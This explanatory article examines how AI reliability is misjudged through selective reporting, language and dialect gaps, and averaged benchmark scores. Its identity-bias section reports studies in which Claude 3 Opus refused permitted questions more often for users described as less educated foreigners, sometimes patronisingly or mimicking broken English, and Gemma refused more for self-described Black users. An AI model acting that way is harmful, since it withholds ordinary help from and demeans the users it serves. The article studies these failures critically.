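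Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, so the 3% is not the success rate on open problems in general. The systems also had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so a system could find a correct argument and still fail. By then AI had already disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem of Erdős's. A list of successes and a low score on a fixed test can both be accurate, because the list shows what AI has solved and the score measures how often it solves a chosen set of problems.

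### Reports that researchers could check

Measuring selective reporting requires knowing what happened to the people who stayed silent. The best evidence comes from outside AI.

On Amazon in 2005, more than 70% of ratings for books, DVDs and videos were four or five stars, and most of the rest were one star. To find out whether opinions were really so divided, researchers had everyone in an experiment review the same music CD, *Mr. A–Z*. Only 3% gave it five stars and 7% gave it one, while the other 90% gave it two to four. Their average rating was also well below the CD's average on Amazon. The comparison combines two selection effects, since Amazon's reviewers had chosen both to buy the CD and to review it.

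Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that most platforms had many ratings at the top, some at the bottom and few in the middle. They also ran experiments and surveys, which confirmed that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write reviews. How lopsided a platform's ratings were depended on how selective its customers were about what they reviewed.

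Sharing can be selective even when it takes little effort. *Selection Effects in Online Sharing* (2013) describes an experiment in which some people's use of an offer was automatically shared with their peers, while others chose whether to share it. Only 23% of those given the choice did so.

#### Conference decisions

Academic conferences provide an unusually clean test of whether online posts are representative, because every author learns whether their paper was accepted and the organisers publish the overall acceptance rate. In *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners*, Zhu, Yin and Zhang (2025) collected posts by authors about their own submissions to large AI conferences on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. For one group of conferences, the true acceptance rate averaged 30.4%, but it was 56.9% among authors who reported their results on Reddit and 62.6% among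 those on Zhihu. For four other conferences, the true rate averaged 21.2% and the rate in posts was 63.0%.

Authors were also selective about which rejections they reported, because those with good scores had more to complain about. At the ICLR conference, the average score of the rejected papers in each set of posts was higher than the scores of 80% to 99% of all rejected papers. On Reddit, the rejected papers from ICLR 2025 had a slightly higher average score than the accepted ones (6.53 against 6.45). Anyone relying on those posts might conclude that reviewers' scores did not affect the decisions.

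Posts can mislead even after the ratio of successes to failures is corrected. Zhu and colleagues reweighted the posts to match the true acceptance rates, and the average scores were still too high. Posts about AI could mislead in the same way. If people mostly post failures on questions that seem easy, readers will misjudge where the system fails as well as how often.

Some authors posted their scores before the decisions came out, when they had no success or failure to report. These authors tended to have borderline scores, probably because they were the least certain of the outcome and most wanted advice. Similarly, people who post about an AI system to ask for help differ from those who post to boast or complain.

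#### Diets and medicines

*How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with a clinical trial. After about six months on the diet, 93% of reviewers (64 of 69) reported losing at least 10 kg. In the trial, 27% of participants (19 of 71) lost that much, even though they met a dietitian weekly for the first two months.

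Solving the formula for the sharing rates shows how much they must have differed to produce these gaps, assuming nothing else distinguished the people who posted from everyone else.

| Reports | True success rate | Success rate in reports | Sharing rate of successes relative to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference decisions, Reddit | 30% | 57% | 3 times |
| Conference decisions, Zhihu | 30% | 63% | 4 times |
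| Four other conferences, both sites | 21% | 63% | 6 times |
| Losing 10 kg or more on the Atkins diet | 27% | 93% | 35 times |

The figure for the diet reflects both survivorship and selective reporting. The trial had six-month results for nearly everyone assigned to the diet, while someone who gave up after three weeks had no six-month result to review. Reviewers may also have weighed more to begin with or exaggerated their success. Fake reviews are a less likely explanation because they would probably cluster around the release of a new edition. When De Barra and colleagues divided the reviews from 1996 to 2012 into ten periods, they found a similar gap in each.

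The researchers also tested whether such reviews affect people's choices. They showed American adults recruited online two diet books, each with three reviews, and asked which diet they would start. One book had typical Amazon reviews, averaging 4.4 stars. The other had reviews averaging 3.5 stars, which the researchers had selected and edited to match the satisfaction and weight loss found in studies. Participants strongly preferred the book with the typical reviews.

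Two further experiments varied the star ratings and the reported weight loss separately. More positive reviews swayed people even when both sets of reviews reported similar weight loss. But when the reviews were equally positive, reports of greater weight loss made no detectable difference. Each experiment had only about 100 participants, the choice was hypothetical, and people who wanted to lose weight might have paid more attention to the amount lost. Still, the results suggest that readers respond more to a reviewer's enthusiasm than to the outcome described.

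#### How a worse product can get a better reputation

Selective reporting can inflate some products' reputations more than others, so reviews can mislead people even when they are only used to compare products. De Barra and colleagues proved that a treatment that is worse in every respect can have a better average among reported outcomes, even when better outcomes are always more likely to be shared.

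Reviews can rank a worse AI tool above a better one. Suppose two tools have 1,000 users each, and both give 300 users excellent results, worth five stars. Tool A gives the other 700 passable results, worth three stars, while tool B gives them bad results, worth one. If every user left a review, tool A would average 3.6 stars and tool B 2.2. But suppose users review only 10% of excellent results, 5% of passable ones and 1% of bad ones. Tool A then gets 30 five-star reviews and 35 three-star reviews, for an average of 3.9. Tool B gets 30 five-star reviews and seven one-star reviews, for an average of 4.2. Tool B rates higher because users with bad results are less likely to post reviews than users with passable ones.

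Something similar may have happened with two cholesterol products. De Barra, in *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments*, found that Benecol lowered cholesterol by about 14 mg/dl and CholestOff by about 13 mg/dl in clinical trials, while Amazon reviewers reported average drops of 45 and 30. CholestOff did slightly better than Benecol when compared with the trials' control groups, but Benecol had the better reputation.

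De Barra calculated that biased reporting added three times as much to CholestOff's reputation as the treatment did, and six times as much to Benecol's. The difference in distortion between the two products barely reached statistical significance, and people who shop online may differ from trial participants. De Barra also notes that people with poor results may have stopped the treatment sooner and had less time to tell anyone.

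### Reports about AI

Studies of AI reviews and posts have described what people say, but they have not compared it with how often the same systems succeeded for the same kinds of user and task. The size and even the overall direction of the distortion for AI are therefore unknown. To measure both, researchers would have to grade a group of users' results independently and then see which ones the users shared.

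#### App reviews

*What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) analysed 17,012 English-language reviews of six AI apps. The reviews showed the familiar split, with 50.6% giving five stars and 25.8% giving one. The most negative topics were advertisements, trouble signing in, server errors and subscription prices. The share of negative reviews on these topics ranged from 73% to 91%, though only 65 reviews were mainly about advertisements.

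An app can have all these problems and still give reliable answers. Claude had the lowest average rating, 3.19 stars, and Microsoft Copilot the highest, 3.99. But Claude also had the most reviews about signing in and message limits, so its rating partly reflects difficulty accessing it. The reviews also came from different periods. All of ChatGPT's were from May 2026, while DeepSeek's went back to September 2025.

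The researchers filtered the reviews further by dropping those of fewer than ten words, which are hard to sort by topic. This removed two-thirds of the English-language reviews they had collected. Most of the discarded reviews were brief praise, so the remaining ones are more critical than the app stores' reviews as a whole.

Even reviews that discuss the quality of the AI can't be used to calculate its failure rate. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) found that 80% of reviews discussing AI performance were positive, while about 18% reported problems such as inaccurate answers, poor memory or slow responses. If each review described one experience and people shared good and bad ones equally, the success rate would be about 82%. It would be 98% if people were ten times as likely to review a bad experience as a good one, and 31% if the reverse were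 true. A review usually sums up many experiences, which makes any such estimate even less certain.

#### Shared conversations

Many chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. Unlike a review, a shared conversation lets readers judge the answer for themselves, but the user has still chosen which conversation to share. *ShareChat* (2025), which collects such conversations, warns that people probably share those they consider appropriate or valuable.

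*ShareChat* also notes an advantage of shared conversations, which is that users were not under observation when they had them. People who know that researchers will collect everything they say to a chatbot may behave differently. WildChat, which Potts and Sudhof used to count invisible failures, carries that risk, but it avoids the distortion that comes from users choosing which conversations to share. In *ShareChat*, over 70% of the conversations are with ChatGPT and under 1% are with Claude, partly because of how the researchers found the links, so a raw count of failures would be weak evidence of which chatbot fails more often.

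#### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from the first three years of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, which opened the day after ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The median poster wrote one post, and about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters, so a few prolific complainers did not dominate the forum. But Reddit's users are more often young, male, white and educated than the general population, and the analysis left out posts with fewer than two comments.

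Dai and colleagues read the forum as a record of what users found "worth posting about" at the time. Posts about basic use and particular applications, such as programming, became less common as ChatGPT became an everyday product. Some of these discussions may have moved to specialised forums, but people also had less reason to report that ChatGPT could do something everyone now expected.

An AI system could look less reliable as it improves if users become less likely to share successes and more likely to share failures. Suppose a new system succeeds 90% of the time, and users share 2% of successes and 2% of failures. Successes then make up 90% of the results they share. Later the system succeeds 98% of the time, but users share only 0.1% of successes and 5% of failures. Successes now make up only about half of the shared results, although the system fails a fifth as often as before. Nobody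 has measured whether sharing rates have changed by anything like this much.

Dai and colleagues found that, among r/ChatGPT posts asking for help, the share saying that ChatGPT was not working as expected rose from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025, while the share asking how to use it fell from 61% to 26%. This doesn't by itself show a decline in quality, because a drop in how-to questions could account for both changes. If 100 requests for help include 61 how-to questions and 17 complaints, and the how-to questions drop to 14 while nothing else changes, 53 requests remain, of which 26% are how-to questions and 32% are complaints.

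The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how overrepresented some groups of users can be in online complaints. OpenAI initially withdrew the older GPT-4o, and posts on the forum rose from the usual 125 a day to about 700. Of the 4,898 posts that week, 1,332 were complaints about the change. At least 30.5% of these complaints involved emotional attachment to the chatbot or its use for emotional support. According to OpenAI's research, such uses made up less than 2% of ChatGPT messages.

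These users were therefore over-represented among the complaints by a factor of about 16, but this does not show that they were 16 times as likely to report a failure when they had one. The change may have harmed people who were attached to GPT-4o more than people who used it to edit emails, so the attached users may have had more failures to report. A small share of messages could also come from a larger share of users.

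Posts can reveal that a problem exists even when they can't show how common it is. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring method that raises an alert when a topic becomes substantially more common on the forum, and tested it on the old posts as if they were arriving day by day. It detected the growth in posts about using ChatGPT for therapy as early as October 29, 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the emotional effects of its product. The alert depended on how the software sorted posts into topics, and the same method never raised an alert when it used the topics learned from the forum's first 16 weeks.

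## Failure rates that differ by language, dialect and user

A chatbot's failure rate can differ between *subgroups*, which are sets of users or requests with something in common, such as a language, a dialect or a kind of task. This can happen even when the subgroups bring it exactly the same tasks. For example, two people who want the same information can face different failure rates if one asks in English and the other in Amharic, or if one writes much like the text the model learned from and the other does not.

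Neither user sees the answer the other would have received. A Swahili speaker who gets a vague reply may conclude that the question was hard, even though an English speaker would have received a precise answer. Comparing notes helps less than people might expect. If a chatbot fails one of two friends on 5% of requests and the other on 10%, each would have to make about 430 requests, and notice every failure, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could learn more by asking the same questions, but copying each other's wording would remove the difference in language that caused the gap.

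Researchers can test for differences in failure rates by sending one model several versions of a question and comparing the answers. They have proposed four main causes of these differences: models learn from less text in some languages, they misread dialects, the quality of their answers follows the quality of the prompt, and their answers change with what users reveal about themselves.

### Languages with less text to learn from

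Language models learn mostly from written text, and far more of it exists in English than in Amharic or Zulu. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) extended an English comprehension test to 11 more languages and compared three models with people. Of the 36 combinations of model and language, only GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian came close to human accuracy. No model did so in English, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. The gap between languages with a lot of text and languages with little was wider among languages not written in the Latin alphabet.

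Users of smaller languages also ask about places and customs that models know less about. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models did well on questions about the United States and worse on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic. Both the subject and the language differ in that comparison, so it can't separate their effects, but an Ethiopian user will often face both problems at once.

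Regional French allows a closer comparison because most of the language stays the same. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 111 models could pick the meaning of an expression from ten options, using 4,633 expressions from Quebec and 4,938 from the standard French of France. One Quebec expression, "attache ta tuque avec de la broche", literally means "fasten your woolly hat with wire" and is used to tell someone to brace themselves.

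Of the 111 models, 73 did significantly better on the expressions from France, 10 did better on those from Quebec and 28 showed no significant difference. Almost all of the 10 that did better on Quebec expressions scored below 20% on them, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. None of the models that developers had adapted for French reached the top group, probably because their extra training text came mostly from France or from machine translation.

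The gap was smaller among the best models, most of which were proprietary. On the Quebec expressions, proprietary models averaged 83%, while open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 35% even after the researchers excluded those that did worse than guessing. But limited hardware kept most of the largest open-weight models out of the test, and the proprietary models may have seen the same online collections of expressions during training. Beauchemin and colleagues also did not test people, so some of the gap may exist because the Quebec expressions are more obscure.

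There is more direct evidence that gaps in refusal rates have narrowed. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused no questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages. If each language had the same number of questions, GPT-5.4's refusal rate in any one language could not have been higher than about 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

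These figures count only explicit refusals. A newer model may give wrong answers to some of the Zulu questions that an older one refused, and users are less likely to notice a wrong answer than a refusal.

### Recognising a dialect and answering it

A model can also fail because it mistakes one kind of English for another. If a British user asks a shopping agent for red pants, an agent that assumes American English will order trousers instead of underwear. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza et al., 2026), which uses this example, tested how well 17 models could identify nine national varieties of English from conversations.

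The best models identified the variety of English correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. None reached 40% on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's leading models in 2025, identified it correctly 33% of the time and labelled it American 31% of the time. Mistaking a Canadian for an American is usually harmless, because most requests mean the same in both countries. The test therefore supports misidentification as a possible cause of failures, but doesn't measure how often it leads to a worse answer.

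When Oh and colleagues trained a small model on their conversations, its accuracy at identifying dialects in real text rose from 39% to 58%, which suggests that developers could fix much of the confusion.

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether dialect makes the answers of three small or older models worse. They used a program that applies grammatical rules to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English, and left the answer options unchanged. In African American English, for example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying."

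The largest drops were measured only on questions that a model had answered correctly in Standard American English. The table compares those drops with the change over all questions for Singaporean English on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Model | Accuracy in Standard American English | Accuracy in Singaporean English | Share of originally correct answers that became wrong |
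|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 34.1% | 34.1% | 21.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 58.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5% | 68.7% | 11.2% |

Gemma lost more than a fifth of its correct answers, but its overall accuracy did not change, so it must have gained as many as it lost. The questions had four options, so a model that scores 34% is often guessing, and almost any change in wording will change which guesses are right. Researchers who keep only the questions a model first got right will miss the gains.

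GPT-4o-mini shows a smaller disadvantage. Out of every 100 questions, about eight went from right to wrong when rewritten in Singaporean English and about five went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by about three percentage points. If a friend gets a correct answer by asking in standard English, a user who asks the same question in Singaporean English still has roughly a one in nine chance of getting a wrong answer. To learn how much of that chance is due to dialect, researchers would also have to reword the questions within standard English and count how many answers changed.

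On the other two tests, which used real Google queries and school science questions, the three models' overall accuracy fell by 1.6 to 5.6 points in Singaporean English and by 0.5 to 3.6 points in African American English.

A few common constructions caused much of the drop in accuracy. Pan and colleagues singled out "y'all", the omission of "is" or "are", and the use of "it" where standard English has "there", as in "It's a man at the door". On questions where one of these applied, that construction alone accounted for at least 45% of the lost correct answers. In the three American dialects the researchers examined this way, the share was between 64% and 85%. Developers might therefore help speakers of several dialects by training models on a small number of constructions.

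#### Whether the dialect was realistic

The program produced the dialect versions of these questions by changing grammar but not vocabulary or spelling, and it drew on a database that describes mainly spoken English. Native speakers who worked with Oh and colleagues found text made from the same database exaggerated and often old-fashioned. About 99% of the time, they preferred text from the researchers' own method to text from a recent method based on that database. People whose writing differs from the program's output may be affected less than these results suggest.

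However, Pan and colleagues cite research in which questions written by speakers of African American English lowered models' performance more than the program's versions did. But many people switch to a more standard style when they write to a chatbot, which takes some effort but may reduce their failure rate. Without samples of what dialect speakers type, it is hard to say whether the measured drops are too large or too small.

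### Accents and speech recognition

An AI system can transcribe a spoken request wrongly before any model tries to answer it. In an influential early test, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got about 35 words in 100 wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers.

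The average error rate for Black speakers was less than twice that for white speakers, but their clips were about 14 times as likely to produce unusable transcripts, defined as those with more than half the words wrong (23% compared with 1.6%). The gap remained when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, so vocabulary and grammar could not fully explain it.

Companies have since replaced the systems of 2020, so these rates do not describe current products. The arithmetic still applies to any system that needs a minimum level of accuracy to be useful. A voice assistant can misunderstand a word or two and still set the right alarm, but it fails completely if it misunderstands too many, so a moderate difference in error rates can make it fail much more often for one group than for another.

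### Prompts written in a second language

Second-language writers may use the same variety of English as native speakers, but less fluently. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) built a dataset called FABLE to find out which features of such writing make answers worse. They had a language model translate real requests for writing help from Chinese-speaking users into several English versions each, 190,911 versions in total.

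The versions differed on a four-level scale, from very poor to excellent, for five features:

- content, meaning how relevant and well developed the ideas are
- organisation
- vocabulary
- language use, meaning grammar and sentence construction
- mechanics, meaning spelling, punctuation, capitals and formatting

The researchers gave 34 open-weight models the same 5,000 versions. Another model graded the answers out of five, using an accurate translation of the original request to determine what the user had wanted.

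The models rarely copied spelling or grammatical errors from prompts into their answers, but prompts with thin content, weak organisation or limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. This disadvantages people who ask a chatbot to write an email because they lack the English to write it themselves.

Each one-level improvement in a feature of the prompt went with an answer scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Content and mechanics had more effect than vocabulary and language use. So bad spelling in a prompt could lead to a worse answer even though the answer contained no spelling mistakes. When the researchers compared prompts with closely matched meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better answers, but organisation made almost no difference and better grammar went with slightly worse answers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that higher-level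 qualities matter more than surface mistakes. This fits what the models mirrored, but it fits the quality scores less well because mechanics was among the strongest influences on them.

A tenth of a point is about half the gain from using a model ten times as large, which the researchers estimate improves answers by only about 0.21 points. Changing the most influential feature from very poor to excellent would improve answers by about 0.42 points, twice as much as the larger model.

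Some of that difference has little to do with language. A prompt with poor content is by definition vague and short of detail, so a human assistant would probably do worse with it too. The prompts were also machine-translated from a single language, and the study graded only the first reply. Real users can explain themselves again, though that takes time a more fluent user would save. The grader's scores correlated at only 0.55 with those of human raters.

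Users who write less fluently may also be less able to judge the responses they get. Suppose a chatbot fails a native speaker on 10% of requests for formal letters and a learner on 20%. If the native speaker notices 90% of the failures and the learner notices 40%, the native speaker sees failures in 9% of requests and the learner in 8%. They would judge the chatbot about equally reliable, although it fails the learner twice as often. Anyone who relies on a chatbot for a skill they lack has the same difficulty noticing its failures.

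### Answers that depend on what users reveal

The gaps described so far come from the wording of a request. Other experiments keep the question the same and change the information the model receives about the person asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies varied in level of education, country of origin and command of English.

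In one experiment, the researchers wrote biographies that differed only in education and country. The table shows how many of 1,000 science exam questions two of the models answered correctly.

| Description of the user | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% |
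| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% |

Claude's failure rate was about 4% with no description of the user and 31% when the user was described as a less educated Iranian, though the questions were identical. GPT-4's rate hardly changed. Llama 3 did worse with every biography, including the more educated American's, so the extra text before the question may have caused part of its decline.

All three models were also significantly less accurate on a set of questions about common misconceptions when the user's biography was written in non-native English. Averaged over both sets of questions, Claude refused to answer 10.9% of the time when the user was described as foreign and less educated, compared with 3.6% when it was given no description of the user. Some of its refusals were patronising, and a few imitated broken English.

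Claude's accuracy on the misconceptions fell for some users described as foreign and rose for others. It was 78% with no description of the user. With a description of a highly educated user, it was 76% for an Iranian man, 72% for an Iranian woman, 82% for a Chinese man and 81% for a Chinese woman.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues formally published the study in January 2026, but it tested models from 2024 or earlier, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers also acknowledge that the biographies they generated were caricatures. In one, a man from a small Russian village begins by explaining that he had little schooling, and few people introduce themselves that way before asking a science question. However, a chatbot with a memory may hold similar details from earlier conversations.

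#### Tests on newer models

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same idea by telling models in a few words who the user was, using 18 identities that included three levels of education. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the misconceptions test varied by at most 3.8 points between identities, compared with 26 points between the extremes in Claude's science results. The shorter descriptions may explain some of the difference, since they contained no life story and no broken English.

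Zhang and colleagues tested three open-weight models on four tasks each. In 10 of the 12 combinations, scores for different user identities were on average less than one point from the mean. The largest exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, whose scores averaged 4.5 points from the mean on a difficult general-knowledge test. Telling the model to ignore the user's identity cut that to 0.6 points, but the same instruction made some other results worse, so users can't rely on it.

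The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using Llama's internal activity. It was right 86% to 87% of the time, whichever identity the user had stated. Llama therefore seems to have had the same information available for everyone, and the stated identity affected which answer it gave.

Telling a model the user's identity outright is probably a harsher test than ordinary use. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared ways of signalling a user's age, gender or race to seven models. They looked for differences in 24 combinations of trait and task.

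| How the model learned about the user | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The user stated it in the message | 20 of 24 |
| Earlier conversations by real people | 9 of 24 |
| A name in the background instructions | 1 of 24 |

Real conversation histories, the most natural of these cues, produced fewer than half as many differences as explicit statements did. Some of the differences were not failures, because tasks such as recommending a salary had no single correct answer.

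*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the form of a cue to a user's race, such as a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation, affected a model's answers more than the race it was meant to signal. The study used 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, some of them answered by GPT-5.2. The changes in a model's answers had a correlation of 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled a Black or a white user, but only 0.66 when different kinds of cue signalled the same race.

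Whether users state their race or write in a dialect can even reverse the result. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 12B failed to complete requests more often when users said they were Black than when they said they were white, but not when the instruction was in African American English. A model can therefore treat two people from the same group differently because only one of them mentions the group.

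### Small average gaps and large individual ones

Most of the gaps measured for dialect or stated identity are a few percentage points. An average gap of 3 points could mean that everyone in a subgroup faces a failure rate 3 points higher, or that a tenth of them face one 30 points higher and the rest see no difference. In an extreme case from the 2024 study, Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points when the user's biography described a less educated Iranian, but by only 4 for a less educated American and by less than 1 for a more educated Iranian. An average for all less educated users, or for all foreign ones, would have hidden most of that drop.

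The evidence is also thinnest for the newest leading models. FABLE used only open-weight models, and Pan and colleagues used small or older ones. The results for Quebec French suggest that gaps are smaller in the best proprietary models, and GPT-4 already showed only a small gap on science questions in 2024. People who can afford a leading model may therefore face smaller gaps than people who use a free or locally run one.

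Some failures are common in every language. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked more than 3,000 answers about the news in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and the organisations described the problems as common to all the countries and languages. The most striking difference was between assistants. Google's Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any of the other three. At least for news, the choice of assistant can therefore matter more than the choice of language, though the versions that the journalists tested have since changed.

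### Advice from a better-served user

A person who gets good results from a chatbot may sincerely recommend it to someone who will get worse ones. In the medical test, GPT-4o would have refused none of an English speaker's questions but one in every 50 of a Zulu speaker's. The English speaker could have asked thousands of questions without learning anything about the Zulu speaker's experience.

Even with a long record, the rule of three's upper limit on the failure rate applies only to requests like the adviser's. If the adviser writes fluent standard English, the limit doesn't apply to the same questions in Quebec French or a learner's English. The person receiving the advice may not know that the wording matters, because the adviser has never had a reason to mention it.

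Public reports have the same weakness. The app reviews and Reddit posts discussed earlier were mostly or entirely in English, so they are mainly evidence of how well the products work in English. Someone who uses a chatbot in Amharic will find few reports from other Amharic speakers and many from people for whom the chatbot may fail much less often.

A Quebec user whose local open-weight model misunderstands half of what they write may also warn a colleague in Paris against it, although it might work well for the colleague. Another person's experience is more relevant if they belong to the same subgroup, but it can still mislead. Tonneau and colleagues found that how people signal who they are can change answers more than the group they belong to. Another person's experience is most informative when they ask for similar things, in the same language and in much the same way.

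## What a published average tells one user

Suppose 80% of the tasks in a test are easy and 20% are hard, and an AI system fails 2% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Its published failure rate is 7.6%. A user whose tasks are 20% easy and 80% hard has a failure rate of 24.4%, more than three times as high. The test is accurate, and the system works as well for this user as for anyone else with the same tasks.

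If the publisher gives a rate for each kind of task, users can weight those rates by their own task mix. A single total is much less useful. The 7.6% could come from a system that never fails hard tasks and fails 9.5% of easy ones, which would put this user's rate at 1.9%. It could also come from a system that never fails easy tasks and fails 38% of hard ones, which would put it at 30.4%. The upper limit follows a simple rule:

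highest possible own failure rate = published failure rate × largest ratio of a task's share of the user's requests to its share of the test

Hard tasks make up 80% of this user's requests but 20% of the test, so the user's failure rate can be at most four times the published average of 7.6%, or 30.4%. If the test leaves out a task the user does, the published average puts no limit on how often that task will fail.

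The task mix can also reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose a second system fails 6% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. Its published failure rate is 7.8%, so it looks slightly worse than the first system. But for the user with mostly hard tasks, it fails 13.2% of the time, while the first system fails 24.4% of the time.

These calculations assume that the system fails on each kind of task as often for the user as it did in the test. That may not hold if the user writes in another language or dialect, words requests differently, or has to supply facts that the test questions already included.

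### Equal averages, different systems

Two systems with the same failure rate on every kind of task can still behave very differently. One might always solve the same 80% of tasks of each kind and always fail the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries.

| | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 80% | over 99.9% |
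| Tasks solved in all five attempts | 80% | 33% |
| Success on a second attempt after a failure | 0% | 80% |

A test that runs each task once gives both systems the same score, but their users would describe them differently. If each user repeats one task every week, four in five users of the steady system never see a failure, and the fifth sees one every week. Users of the erratic system all see about ten failures a year. Trying again helps them if they can tell that the first answer was wrong. Users of the steady system gain nothing by trying again, but they can learn which tasks to avoid.

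### Repeated tests of AI agents

To measure such differences, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. Where possible, they also turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's word choice.

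Their measure of *outcome consistency* is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the system solves a task. The steady system would score 1, because its p is always 1 or 0, and the erratic system would score 0.36 over many runs. With only five runs per task, chance would raise the erratic system's expected score to about 0.49, and a system that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for judging one model alone.

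Rabanser and colleagues also measured three other properties that an average success rate leaves out:

- *Robustness* compares accuracy before and after a harmless change, such as asking to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".
- *Predictability* compares the confidence a model reports with its results.
- *Severity* distinguishes a slip in formatting from a deleted file, though an average counts each as one failure.

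To be useful, a model's confidence must be calibrated, and it must also be lower when the model is wrong than when it is right. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' results vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Most models coped well with tool errors and changed data formats, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models' confidence matched their average accuracy better. It also distinguished failures from successes better on customer-service tasks, but not on research tasks.

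Newer models broke fewer rules in the customer-service test. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers' safety score multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, and subtracts the result from 1. Because this score is an average, a system that does minor harm (weighted 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that does severe harm (weighted 1) in 1%. Averages hide rare disasters, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement.

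The overall score rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in research tasks. The rise may be small partly because resistance to tool errors and to format changes together make up two-ninths of the score, and most models were already close to the maximum on both. The 191 tasks are also a narrow sample, and the researchers tried only one way of connecting each model to its tools on each test.

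A system with high enough accuracy would also be consistent. One that solved every task 99% of the time would score 0.96 for consistency. Until accuracy is that high, a user who gets a good answer today cannot assume that the same request will work tomorrow.

### Tasks with several steps

A success rate for single answers can greatly overstate how often a longer job will succeed. If a job has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability s, the whole job succeeds with probability sⁿ.

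| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A user who gets one bad answer in 20 may reasonably consider a chatbot fairly reliable. If the same user gives an agent a job with 20 such steps, the job will fail nearly two times in three. People who ask for single answers and people who delegate whole projects can therefore disagree about the same model even though neither group has misjudged it.

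The figures in the table apply to an agent that never repairs its mistakes. If the agent fixes four in five of its failed steps, a 95% success rate per step becomes 99%, and a ten-step job succeeds 90% of the time instead of 60%. A person who reviews each step can make the same repairs. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the others may be useful as an assistant yet unacceptable when it works alone.

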